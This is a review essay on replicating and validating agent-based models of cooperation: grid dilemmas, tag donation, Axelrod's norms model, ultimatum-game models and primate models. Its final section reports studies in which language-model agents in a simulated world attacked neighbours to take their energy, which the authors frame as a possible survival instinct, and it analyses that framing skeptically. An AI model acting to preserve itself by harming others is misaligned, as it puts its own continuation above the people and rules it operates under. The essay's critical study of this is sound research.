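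Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with further simulations. They placed the cells at random in two or three dimensions, made the winner of each cell partly a matter of chance, and let interactions happen in continuous time. They reported that the essential results still held.

Both sides were right, because the answer depends on how much a defector gains. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in the textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, reran the model with a temptation of 1.85 and found that any of four changes was enough to ruin cooperation:

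- Updating agents one at a time eliminated it.
- So did stopping agents from playing themselves. A cooperator on the border then scores 5 instead of 6, and the defectors facing it no longer switch.
- Paying two defectors 0.1 each, which makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma, left at most a few clusters of the original cooperators. Border defectors now score 6.15.
- Having agents choose at random 5% of the time cut the share of cooperators to about 3%, nearly all of them there by accident.

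When the temptation was 1.3, more than half the agents cooperated even with all four changes made at once. At that temptation, a defector on the border scores only 4.4, while a cooperator scores 5.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, varied the payoffs, the number of neighbours and the rule for changing strategy. Timing made little difference over most of the range, though Huberman and Glance's game was an exception. The rule for changing strategy, which neither side in the 1993 dispute had raised as a problem, mattered far more. Both sides had made agents always copy their most successful neighbour. When agents instead looked at one random neighbour and copied it with a probability that rose with that neighbour's advantage, the grid's benefit to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma practically disappeared. The benefit remained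 in the stag hunt, where cheating brings no reward.

The same rule explained conflicting results for the hawk-dove game. One team had found that placing agents on a grid reduced the number of hawks, while another had found that it often increased the number. According to Roca and colleagues, only the first team's agents copied the best neighbour.

The episode is still known as a simple debunking. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024), which reports a replication of a different grid model, describes the 1992 patterns as "simple artefacts" of synchronous updating. That description is accurate for the patterns, but it does not justify dismissing the idea that neighbours can sustain cooperation.

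### Giving to agents with the same tag

*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) seemed to show a new way for generosity between strangers to evolve. Each of the simulation's 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. In every generation, each agent meets three others at random and donates to any whose tag differs from its own by no more than its tolerance. A donation lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. The program then compares each agent with another chosen at random and gives an offspring to the higher scorer. One offspring in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly altered tolerance.

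Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents donated in 73.6% of meetings, although they had no memory and little chance of meeting again. Riolo and colleagues concluded that an arbitrary resemblance, such as an accent or a style of hat, could support cooperation without repeated dealings or reputations.

Tolerance could not fall below zero, however, so an agent had to donate to anyone with exactly the same tag. This rule covered most meetings, since up to 97% of the agents in a dominant cluster shared one identical tag in Riolo and colleagues' own results. In *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, Roberts and Sherratt (2002) let tolerance drop slightly below zero, which allowed an agent to refuse everybody, and the donation rate fell to 1.48%.

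In their reply, Riolo and colleagues objected that the new version produced refusers too easily. The objection was reasonable, because an agent with zero tolerance has a 10% chance of passing on an altered tolerance, and half of those changes lower it, so about one in twenty of its offspring would refuse everyone. When Riolo and colleagues made such mutants rarer, cooperation could return, though how much also depended on the number of meetings and how much givers lost by giving. Refusers still invaded each cluster, but a new cluster with a different tag could grow in its place.

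Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, built two independent versions of the model. These matched each other and most, but not all, of the published figures. With two meetings per generation instead of three, the donation rate was 4.3% in the original and 42.6% in their versions.

The difference came from how ties were handled. In the published description, the agent with the higher score produced the offspring, but there was no rule for equal scores. Edmonds and Hales had picked a winner at random in those cases. When they instead always kept the agent whose turn it was, they got 4.4%, and their other figures also agreed with the published ones.

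They then tested the claim itself. When they changed "no more than its tolerance" to "less than its tolerance", identical agents with zero tolerance no longer had to donate, and donations fell to 0.0% at every setting. Adding a very small random error whenever a tag passed from parent to offspring cut the rate from 73.7% to 4.0%. When they fixed every agent's tolerance at zero, donations stayed at 75.3%, so donation did not require the ability to tolerate small differences.

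That last figure comes from the version with random tie-breaking. Under the original tie rule, zero tolerance produced no donations with three meetings per generation. If nobody donates, all scores are equal, so each agent replaces itself and no two agents ever come to share a tag. Tolerance therefore did help in the original program, by starting the first clusters.

Edmonds and Hales restated the finding as one about "compulsory donation to others who have identical heritable tags", which holds only where the agents can copy themselves exactly. Roberts and Sherratt also recognised that this is close to kin altruism among clones. Accents and hats are poor examples of it, because people copy both imperfectly and can recognise a compatriot without giving him anything.

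### Punishing those who fail to punish

The third case concerns the desire to punish cheats. In Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), each of 20 agents inherits a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness, both on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh. An agent has four opportunities to defect per generation. Each time, the program randomly draws the probability of being seen, and the agent defects if its boldness exceeds that probability. A defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness, losing 2 points itself and taking 9 from the defector.

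Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in several ways, and he correctly judged that the norm against defecting would eventually collapse. He then added a metanorm, which let agents also punish anyone who saw a defection and didn't punish it. With the metanorm, the norm held in all five runs.

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the metanorm version 1,000 times, for a million generations each time. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed later.

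The reason is that the norm works too well. Suppose that everyone always punishes, and let *s* be the chance of being seen. A defector gains 3 while the others lose 1, which puts it 4 ahead. On average the 19 others take 9 × 19 × *s* = 171*s* from it, and each of them spends 2*s* doing so. The defector's lead is therefore

4 − 169*s*,

and defecting is an advantage only if *s* is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The smallest boldness above zero is one seventh, or 14%, which is far too bold. Nearly all agents end up with a boldness of zero and never defect. Vengeful and forgiving agents then score the same, so vengefulness drifts. Sooner or later a bold mutant arrives when few agents are vengeful, and its descendants take over.

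This also explains why, surprisingly, the norm held in almost every run when Galán and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10. The threshold rises to 11/169, or 6.5%, and an agent with a boldness of one seventh does only slightly worse than one that never defects, so enough defections occur to keep vengefulness useful. Galán and Izquierdo add that this depends on one trait governing both kinds of punishment. If each kind had its own trait, agents could obey the norm and leave the punishing to others.

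Other changes destroyed the norm sooner. In Axelrod's version, an agent that never punished could in principle be fined 342 times in one round and lose 3,078 points, while a single defection earned 3. Galán and Izquierdo divided the payoffs for punishing non-punishers by ten, which they considered more realistic, since people who complain about a latecomer seldom complain about colleagues who keep quiet. The norm then collapsed quickly. It did so too when the program chose parents by comparing random pairs of agents, a method that fits Axelrod's verbal argument as well as the one he used.

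Axelrod's rule was to copy an agent twice if it scored at least one standard deviation above the average. When all agents have the same score, the standard deviation is zero, so every agent qualifies. In that case, Galán and Izquierdo copied every agent twice and removed half at random, and they warned in a note that another procedure could alter the long-run results. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) rechecked the model in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, copying every agent once instead. The norm collapsed in 13% of their 1,000 runs, compared with nearly 70% of Galán and Izquierdo's. Removing half the copies at random adds chance variation in vengefulness when nothing else is holding it steady.

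Galán and Izquierdo had found that a lower mutation rate made the norm collapse sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues found a more complicated pattern, though they did only ten runs at each rate. The norm collapsed most often, in 80% of runs, when each bit of inherited code had about a 0.5% chance of flipping. At 0.01% it never collapsed, but with so few mutations, a million generations may be too short to show whether it eventually would.

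Galán and Izquierdo point out that nothing in the model fixes how long a time step lasts. If the agents are people imitating successful neighbours, which is how Axelrod described the process, a "generation" might be a month. At 25 years per generation, 100 generations is 2,500 years and a million is 25 million years, far longer than humans have existed, so an evolutionary psychologist could treat a norm that lasts 100,000 generations as permanent. But the smaller payoffs and the other way of choosing parents bring the norm down much sooner, so this argument applies only to Axelrod's exact settings.

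### Mistakes, artefacts and real conditions

None of these reversals came from a coding error, in which a program does something its author did not intend. Karl Sims's swimmers, which exploited a fault in the simulated physics, are an example of such an error. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can also affect results. A computer that adds 1.4 five times does not get exactly 7, and in a model where the best neighbour always wins, that small difference can decide a tie.

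A real dependence involves a condition that varies in nature and that somebody could measure, at least in principle. The finding that cooperation requires a low reward for defecting would be an example. An artefact, by contrast, comes from a choice that the modeller made, deliberately or by default, thinking it would not matter. Riolo and colleagues' theory does not address ties, and no biologist could discover which tie rule is correct.

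| Choice that changed | Published result | Result after the change | Artefact or real condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: agents update one at a time (temptation 1.85) | About 32% cooperate | None cooperate | Real: whether breeding is synchronised |
| Grid: agents no longer always copy the best neighbour | Cooperation persists in some prisoner's dilemmas | Almost no benefit from the grid | Real: how often luck beats success |
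| Tags: agents can refuse identical partners | 73.6% donate | 1.48% donate | Real: whether cheats can arise |
| Tags: offspring inherit tags with slight errors | 73.6% donate | 4.0% donate | Real: how faithfully a mark is inherited |
| Tags: random winner when scores tie (two meetings) | 4.3% donate | 42.6% donate | Artefact |
| Norms: a million generations instead of 100 | Norm holds in 5 of 5 runs | Norm collapses in nearly 70% of runs | Artefact, if the claim is that norms last |
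| Norms: one copy each when all scores are equal | Norm collapses in nearly 70% of runs | Norm collapses in 13% of runs | Artefact |
| Norms: reward for defecting is 10 instead of 3 | Norm usually collapses | Norm holds in almost all runs | Real: how tempting the offence is |

The last column depends on what the modeller was claiming. Updating everyone at once reasonably describes an insect that breeds once a year and dies, and Huberman and Glance accepted that seasons can synchronise reproduction. Human births and deaths are spread over the year and generations overlap, so updating one individual at a time describes people better. Someone who cited the 1992 grid to explain cooperation in foraging bands would therefore be relying on an artefact of simultaneous updating, though an entomologist who cited it for a seasonal insect might not be.

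Most of the rows marked "real" also describe conditions that the original modellers did not present as conditions. Riolo and colleagues, for example, wrote about similarity and did not set out to study populations without cheats.

### Remedies

Axelrod himself called replication "one of the hallmarks of cumulative science". Modellers have several ways of making it easier, and these catch different faults.

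Sharing code lets others check what a program did. The *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, which published both Galán and Izquierdo's study and Edmonds and Hales's, now puts an Open Code badge on articles whose source code is in a public archive, such as Vermeer, Hjorth and colleagues' *Leveraging Modularity During Replication of High-Fidelity Models* (2020). But running the same program again repeats its hidden choices, so Riolo and colleagues' code would have returned about 4.3% every time. Edmonds and Hales noticed the tie rule only because they had written their own programs from the published description. They could attribute the mismatch to that description with some confidence because two separate rebuilds had differed from the published results in the same way.

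Rebuilding a simulation is slow when its published description is vague. Radax and Rengs tried to reproduce a spatial prisoner's dilemma by Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling. They matched its general behaviour but not all its numbers, and suspected that unstated assumptions were the reason. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) notes that modellers often update agents one at a time without mentioning it, two decades after Huberman and Glance's work. Standard formats are meant to prevent such gaps. The most widely used is the ODD protocol (for "overview, design concepts, details"), which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006. Modellers who follow it state, among other things, the order in which events happen and whether agents update together.

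Even with a complete description of his simulation, Axelrod could not have known that his norm was fragile without many more runs over a wide range of settings, and in 1986 he did not have the computing power for them. Running a simulation over many settings can still mislead if each run is too short. Roca and colleagues rejected an earlier survey of games on grids, which had found that the benefit of space was robust, partly because its simulations with random copying had stopped at less than a tenth of the time they needed to settle.

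Algebra can reveal effects that a parameter sweep would miss. Galán and Izquierdo found the effect of a larger temptation payoff in their equations before looking for it in the simulation. They also treated Axelrod's program as one of several possible implementations of the same theory, and replaced his method of choosing parents with three others. A sweep over payoffs and mutation rates would not have tested that method, because it is not a numerical parameter.

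## Comparing simulated populations with human and animal behaviour

Researchers can replicate a simulation's result even if the simulation resembles no real population. To check the resemblance, they compare the behaviour that evolved in the simulation with what people or animals do. The ultimatum game, in which neither player gets anything if the responder refuses the proposer's offer, is a good case for this comparison because experimenters have run it in many societies.

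### The gap between offers and demands

In the ultimatum game, proposers usually offer a substantial share of the money, and responders refuse some offers. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive offer, and proposers who knew this would offer as little as they could. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) brings together the results of several meta-analyses. Proposers offered 41.5% of the sum on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders' average acceptance threshold (the smallest share they would take) was 27.1%. In results pooled from 97 studies, an even split was the most common offer, and fewer than 4% of offers were for a tenth of the sum or less.

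The gap of 14.4 percentage points between the average offer and the average threshold is harder to explain than the generous offers themselves. A modeller can easily get generous offers by making responders demanding. If every responder refuses less than 40%, a proposer does best by offering 40%, and neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone (a Nash equilibrium). But the average threshold in that population is also 40%, so there is no gap. If every responder accepted 27%, a proposer who cut its offer from 41% to 27% would keep the difference at no risk, so selection should close the gap.

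Variation among responders changes this calculation. Suppose a quarter of them demand at least 10%, a quarter at least 20% and half at least 40%, for an average of 27.5%. A proposer who offers 10% keeps 90% but succeeds only a quarter of the time, for an average of 22.5% of the sum. Offering 20% brings in 40% on average and offering 40% brings in 60%, so the most generous of these offers is also the most profitable. The remaining question is why responders' thresholds stay varied and well above zero although every refusal loses them money.

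### Thirty-six explanations of fairness

Modellers have proposed many explanations for generous offers. In *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* (2016), Debove, Baumard and André reviewed 36 models from the previous 30 years and sorted them into six families. They rebuilt five of the best-known models as agent-based simulations to compare them. They found no consensus among researchers, and possibly no debate. Schank and Miller use the same classification and add a seventh family, based on kinship.

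| Family | Main ingredient |
|---|---|
| Alternating roles | Players take turns as proposer and responder |
| Reputation | Past behaviour affects what others offer or whom they choose to play |
| Noise | Mutation or error keeps producing unusual offers and thresholds |
| Spite | Refusing a low offer harms the proposer |
| Spatial structure | Agents play their neighbours on a grid or network |
| Empathy | Agents offer what they would accept themselves |
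| Kin selection | Agents treat relatives differently |

When several mechanisms produce the same observation, we cannot tell from that observation alone which of them was at work. This is called an identification problem. A generous average offer, for instance, is compatible with every row of the table. Other patterns can rule out some of the mechanisms. For example, people's offers differ from their thresholds, but some empathy models set each agent's offer equal to its threshold, so they cannot reproduce that gap.

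### Generosity from mutation

The noise family includes a 2013 model by David Rand and colleagues. Each of its 100 agents inherits an offer and a threshold, and plays every other agent in both roles. The program then removes one agent at random and picks a parent with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*wπ*</sup>, where *π* is the agent's average payoff and *w* is the strength of selection. A mutant gets a new offer and threshold, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Generous offers evolve when *w* is small. At *w* = 0.001, an agent that averages half the sum is only 0.05% more likely to reproduce than one that earns nothing.

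Akdeniz and van Veelen (*Evolution and the ultimatum game*, 2021) rebuilt this model and an older one from 1995. They concluded that both results came mainly from a bias in the mutations. Selection lowers thresholds, and offers then fall too. But mutants drawn from the whole range have an average offer and threshold of 0.5, so mutation keeps pushing both back up. When they limited each mutation to a change of at most 0.1 in either direction, offers and thresholds fell considerably.

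Weakening selection further could still raise the averages to human levels. With no selection at all, though, offers average 0.5 because that is the middle of the range. A modeller can get any average between 0 and 0.5 by adjusting the strength of selection, *w*, so matching the human average this way is weak evidence that the model is right.

The unbiased version keeps one plausible mechanism. Suppose the sum is 10 euros. A responder who refuses 1 euro loses 1 euro, while a proposer who offers 1 euro when the responder would have accepted 2 loses 8. Selection therefore acts more strongly on proposers than on responders. When mutations are small and frequent, this opens a gap between offers and thresholds.

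Other patterns count against weak selection. When mutations are rare, almost everyone in the simulated population makes the same offer at any one time, and this shared offer drifts across the whole range. The generous average appears only when offers are averaged over the whole run. Real people's offers vary far more within a population than the simulated ones do, and their average offers differ far less between populations. Simulated offers and thresholds also drift almost independently, so the average offer is often below the average threshold.

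The distribution of thresholds also rules out other models in which refusing never benefits the responder. In such models, a lower threshold is always at least as good as a higher one, so zero should be the most common threshold and higher ones steadily rarer. But when Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments in which responders had to state in advance the smallest share they would accept, fewer thresholds lay below 25% than between 25% and 50%. They concluded that a model can explain human refusals only if being the kind of person who refuses brings some benefit.

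They also tested whether people might be selfish but bad at maximising their earnings. A selfish player who makes mistakes would accept an offer of nothing half the time, because both answers pay the same, and would accept any positive offer more often than not. When offered nothing, real responders accept less than half the time, and they refuse some low positive offers more often than they accept them.

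One remaining explanation for why people refuse low offers is commitment. In a model that Nowak and two colleagues published in 2000, proposers sometimes find out what a responder has accepted before, and they offer less to responders who have accepted low offers. Each refusal still loses the responder money, but someone known to refuse low offers gets better ones. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's version, the proposer has a fixed probability of knowing the responder's threshold, which is the lowest offer the responder will accept. As Akdeniz and van Veelen raised this probability from zero, average thresholds rose, and so did the offers of proposers who knew nothing about their partner.

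The modeller still decides how often proposers know a responder's threshold. Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge that this should evolve too, since demanding responders gain when others know their threshold and lenient ones gain by hiding theirs. When proposers always know the threshold, they do best to match it, even if it is far above half. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect that proposers could resist such demands, but their model gives proposers no way to do so.

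### Groups and birth intervals

Schank and Miller tried to match several human patterns at once by changing how agents reproduce. Up to 10,000 agents live in groups, which split when they reach a maximum size of 20 to 100. Each step, an agent plays one ultimatum game with another member of its group, for an average of 10 units of food. It can reproduce once it has collected enough food and a minimum interval has passed since its last birth. This interval represents pregnancy, nursing and the return of fertility, which together take about three years in human populations without contraception. Offspring inherit offers and thresholds, and 10% of them move to a neighbouring group if there is one.

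A worked example suggests how the interval protects generosity. Suppose the interval is 150 games and a birth requires 750 units of food. In a group of ten where everyone offers 40% and accepts it, an agent gets 6 units as proposer and 4 as responder. It averages 5 units per game, so it reaches 750 just as the interval ends. Now suppose one agent offers only 30%, and everyone accepts. It averages 5.5 units and has enough food after about 136 games, but it must still wait until game 150 to reproduce. The other nine each lose a little and have to wait a game or two longer. Without the interval, the stingy agent would reproduce about 10% faster than agents did when everyone offered 40%.

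If one responder in five refuses the 30% offer, the stingy agent averages 4.8 units and needs 156 games. Schank and Miller argue that refusals matter most at the group level, because they destroy food that agents could have used to reproduce. Groups whose offers are well above their thresholds waste less food, grow faster and split more often.

The table compares their results with the human figures, for populations that started with random offers and thresholds.

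| | Average offer | Gap between offer and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 14.4 points |
| Groups, with a minimum interval | About 40% or more | 16 to 20 points |
| Groups, no minimum interval | About 30% | 6 to 9 points |
| No groups, with or without the interval | About 20% | About 9 points |

Both conditions were necessary for a close match. The distributions of offers and thresholds also broadly resembled the human ones, and refusals declined as offers rose, much as they do among humans. There were somewhat fewer refusals overall than among humans, especially in large groups. Kinship seems to have contributed little, since letting half of all offspring leave their parents' group made almost no difference.

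Biased mutation is also an unlikely cause of the high offers. When Schank and Miller raised the mutation rate from 1% to 10%, offers fell, most of all in large groups. Offers stayed high when they lowered the rate to 0.1%. The 10% rate also illustrates the identification problem. With groups of up to 20, it gave roughly the right average offer, threshold and gap, so the averages alone would not rule out either this version or the one with less mutation. But its distributions were wrong. Agents refused over 27% of offers of half or more, compared with about 4% in people and 2.5% in the simulation with less mutation.

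### How secure is the match?

The simulation depends on a close balance between food and time. Schank and Miller set the food needed for a birth at exactly the average amount an agent collects during the minimum interval if nobody refuses an offer. Raising or lowering this requirement by 1% changed little. But when agents needed 8% to 10% more food and the interval was at least 200 games, offers fell close to the level found without intervals.

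Making food easier to get had stranger effects. In groups of up to 100 with long birth intervals, reducing the food needed by at least 4% often lowered offers to the level of a population without groups. In groups of up to 20 with an interval of 500 games, a 6% reduction raised the average offer to 87%. Results were steadier with intervals of only 25 or 50 games. Schank and Miller reasonably reply that birth intervals would evolve to suit the food supply, but the intervals in their model cannot evolve.

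The rule for groups with an odd number of members also matters, because one agent is left without a partner. Schank and Miller have that agent play someone who has already played, and only the leftover agent keeps its share. They also tried three alternatives, such as letting both agents keep their shares or leaving the odd one out. The choice made a substantial difference in groups of up to 20, the size used in the example they compare with human data, and much less in larger groups. The closeness of the match in that example therefore depends partly on the rule, but generous offers do not, since they also evolved in larger groups.

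Their explanation also does not account for the thresholds. If a wide gap is advantageous because it prevents refusals, responders that accept any offer would be better still. Akdeniz and van Veelen's argument implies that refusing must bring some benefit, and Schank and Miller do not identify one. The simulation may provide one, since refusing a low offer takes more from the proposer than from the responder, but nobody has isolated it.

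Matching several patterns is better evidence than matching one average, because a model with the wrong mechanism is less likely to reproduce them all. But Schank and Miller knew these patterns when they built their model, and it has many settings. A stronger test is to predict something that played no part in building the model.

Akdeniz and van Veelen cite experiments in which people's refusals depended on whether a person or a computer had made the offer, and on what other offers the proposer could have made. Commitment would explain this, because punishing a proposer who had no choice is pointless. Schank and Miller's agents respond only to the size of the offer, so they would treat a person and a computer alike.

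Simulated populations can also be tested against human ideas of fairness outside the ultimatum game. People often think that whoever contributed more should receive more. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, noted that the evolutionary reason for this was still unknown despite all the research on fairness. People also expect the strong to share with the weak even when the strong could take everything, which Debove, Baumard and André set out to explain in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*. A model that produces only even splits between equals has not yet been tested against either pattern.

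Another noise-based model shows how easily researchers can add explanations. In *The Evolution of Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, Hintze and Hertwig extended Rand and colleagues' model so that agents could evolve to recognise kin. Generous offers then evolved without extremely weak selection. Relatedness hardly mattered in Schank and Miller's simulation, so the two models explain the same human generosity in contradictory ways.

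### Monkeys that seem to return favours

Researchers who model animals face the identification problem too. In many group-living species, individuals give most help to those that help them most. Reciprocity could produce this pattern, but so could a mechanism that the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal described in 2002, which needs no memory of favours. An animal might prefer companions of its own age or rank, or whoever is usually nearby. Those companions would tend to prefer it for the same reason, so they would help each other.

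Campennì and Schino (2016), in *Symmetry-based reciprocity*, tested this idea with 50 agents, each tagged with a random number. At every step, each agent considered a few others, ten for example, and helped the one whose tag was closest to its own. After 1,000 steps, some pairs helped each other often and others hardly ever, and agents that gave more to a partner also tended to receive more from it. Agents that moved about and helped whichever agent was nearest produced similar results, and both versions resembled real animal groups.

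Campennì and Schino then added selection. Helping took 1 unit of fitness from the helper and gave the recipient between 1.1 and 50. In each generation the least successful fifth of agents left no offspring, the most successful fifth left two each and the rest left one. Agents that never helped always took over, even when they started as five of the 50 agents and help gave the recipient 50 times what the helper lost. Having a similar tag did not depend on helping others, so selfish agents received help and gave none.

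Campennì and Schino provisionally recommend abandoning the mechanism as an explanation of reciprocity in animals. They note that they simulated only help that leaves the helper worse off, and that simulations cannot prove that something is impossible. They also gave every agent a new tag or position in each generation, so relatives could not favour one another. Help for similar agents did evolve in Hammond and Axelrod's model, where neighbours were mostly relatives. Monkeys often live among relatives too, so kinship could sustain a preference for nearby companions in a real troop.

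Campennì and Schino favour an alternative called emotional bookkeeping, in which receiving help makes an animal like the helper more, so it need not remember each favour. Evers, de Vries and colleagues (2015) built this into simulated macaques and concluded that both emotional bookkeeping and high partner selectivity were necessary for reciprocal relationships to emerge. That may hold in their simulation, but Campennì and Schino's agents showed a form of two-way helping without emotional bookkeeping. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers could check whether a monkey's preference for a partner changes after that partner stops helping, while age, rank and distance stay the same.

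### Dominance in DomWorld

DomWorld, by the biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk, is the most widely published agent-based model of primate behaviour. Its agents move about, stay near one another and sometimes fight, but they do not reproduce. Low-ranking agents usually lose and run away, which leaves dominant agents in the middle of the group, as in many macaque, capuchin and baboon groups. Biologists had proposed that animals evolved a preference for the middle because predators strike at the edge. DomWorld produces the same pattern without this preference, so the pattern alone is not evidence that the preference evolved.

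Finding dominant monkeys in the centre of a group is not evidence that real monkeys follow DomWorld's rules. In *Better Safe than Sorry* (2011), Evers and colleagues produced the same arrangement from differences in how agents fled, how they avoided others or how fast they moved. They note in *The EMO-Model* (2014) that sets of rules which produce a similar spatial arrangement may still differ in other respects. Observers should look at those other respects to find out which rules monkeys follow.

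Bryson, Ando and Lehmann (2007), in *Agent-based modelling as scientific method*, compared DomWorld with macaques more broadly and found significant discrepancies. For example, ranks changed too much and low-ranking agents won too many fights. Students at the University of Bath had earlier tried to rebuild the program from Hemelrijk's papers, but none reproduced quite the behaviour she reported until one found a missing detail.

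Bryson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model was not fragile, because its other results still held and modellers could extend it to correct the problems. This makes DomWorld useful for developing ideas about macaques, but also harder to refute, since its users can extend it after each mismatch. Moore made a similar complaint about the central assumption of evolutionary psychology.

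Some models produce such varied results that almost any animal would match one of them. In *Pain expressiveness and altruistic behavior*, Williams, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) simulated a generic mammal that could show or hide pain and could help or ignore others in pain. They ran 100 simulations from the same starting population. In 60% of them, all the agents ended up hiding pain and ignoring others, and in 24% they all showed pain and helped. A species of either kind would fit the model, so observing one would do little to test it. Williams and colleagues say that their findings may or may not hold for particular species.

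### Human customs and unknown ancestors

Human data pose a further difficulty because people's behaviour comes from culture as well as genes. Akdeniz and van Veelen warn that most experiments use participants from rich, Western, industrialised societies. In a study of 15 populations, the offer that would earn a proposer the most was relatively high among American university students and people in rural Missouri, because many responders there demanded a lot. A modeller who tries to match such figures may be using genetic evolution to explain a recent custom.

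Schank and Miller cite a finding that genetic differences account for 42% of the variation in responders' behaviour. This suggests that genes influence the behaviour, but it does not show that selection set the average. Genes could explain much of why people in a town have different thresholds even if custom explained why the town's thresholds were high overall.

Schank and Miller accept that generosity might have spread as a custom rather than through genes, since generous offers benefit groups in their model whether people learn or inherit the tendency to make them. However, they did not simulate social learning. In most models of social learning, agents copy whoever earns the most, but in this simulation agents who earn more do not necessarily have more children.

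The ancestral conditions are uncertain too. Nobody knows how often human ancestors divided food in a way that resembled an ultimatum game, so Schank and Miller tried between 25 and 500 games per birth interval. They had no figures for how often young adults changed groups, either. Their simulation has only one level of group, whereas real foragers belong to networks that range from families to regional populations of more than 800 people. Estimates of prehistoric war deaths, on which Bowles's calculation depends, are disputed for similar reasons, although in that case researchers can examine skeletons.

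Schank and Miller point out that their simulated populations made average offers of between 34% and 56%, depending on the settings, and that the average offers in about 92% of experimental studies fall in nearly the same range. This shows only that the model can produce this variety. A much harder test would be to use birth intervals and group sizes, which can be measured in living societies, to predict how much a society's members would offer. However, the prediction could succeed whether those offers came from inherited psychology or from local custom.

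## Populations of learning agents and language models

Schank and Miller's agents are born with an offer and a threshold and never change either. People adjust their offers as they gain experience and see what others do. Some researchers therefore use agents that learn, and since about 2023 many have used large language models, which learn from human writing.

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives rewards that the modeller has defined, and adjusts its neural network to receive more. Developers train a language model to predict text that people wrote, then train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. To turn it into an agent, a researcher describes a situation in words (the prompt) and carries out the action the model names in its reply. Most populations of either kind do not evolve, because they have no inheritance or selection. Their agents may eat, kill and die, but this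 does not change the traits of later agents.

In a well-known early example from 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind put two reinforcement learners in a small simulated world with apples. Each agent earned a reward for every apple it collected and could fire a beam that briefly disabled its rival. Firing itself earned no reward. The agents learned to fire often where apples were scarce and less often where they were plentiful. An evolutionary psychologist might expect the same of an animal shaped by natural selection, but these agents had not evolved. Learning within one lifetime can evidently produce aggression that fits its circumstances. DeepMind later built Melting Pot (2021), a larger set of worlds for studying cooperation among trained agents.

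### Killing and sharing without food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Its language-model agents live on a 30-by-30 grid and see only the 5-by-5 square around them. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. A food source gives 50, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. An agent can also send messages, give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour to take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt lists these options without telling the agent to survive.

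In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The table shows the share of trials with an attack or a gift. In the "game" trials, the prompt had one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attack | Attack ("game") | Gift | Gift ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
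| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates over 80% in the strongest models, but only GPT-4o reached that level. They do not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and spreads they report for gifts are consistent with six trials per model and prompt. With so few trials, chance could explain a good deal of the variation. If the extra sentence had made no difference to GPT-4o, a gap at least as large as the one between five attacks and one in six trials would still occur about 8% of the time. A model with a 30% chance of attacking in each trial would make no attacks in six trials about 12% of the time.

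Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a "game" because its other attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the added sentence about a game may just have made the situation resemble a different kind of human text.

Nothing the agents did in the test could affect their reproductive success either, because they had 40 units between them and reproducing took 150. Killing the other agent could delay the killer's death by at most 20 steps. In a separate experiment with plenty of food, agents running GPT-4o mini reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami see signs of an intrinsic reproductive drive in this, but reproducing was one of the few actions the prompt offered. Every offspring also ran the same model with the same basic instructions, so selection had no inherited differences to act on.

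Another experiment tested whether agents would risk death to complete a task. They had to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone, and the prompt warned that anyone who stepped on the poison would soon die. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it crossed the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, but with poison in the way they advanced only about 7 cells on average, roughly half as far as on the safe path. An agent may have turned back because it expected to die before reaching the treasure, which would not require an instinct to survive for its own sake.

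### Five towns with the same rules

Researchers at the company Emergence AI observed language-model agents for a much longer period of 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents in roles such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. The agents had more than 40 places to visit and over 120 possible actions. They kept diaries, passed laws by a 70% vote and had to keep earning energy to stay alive. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

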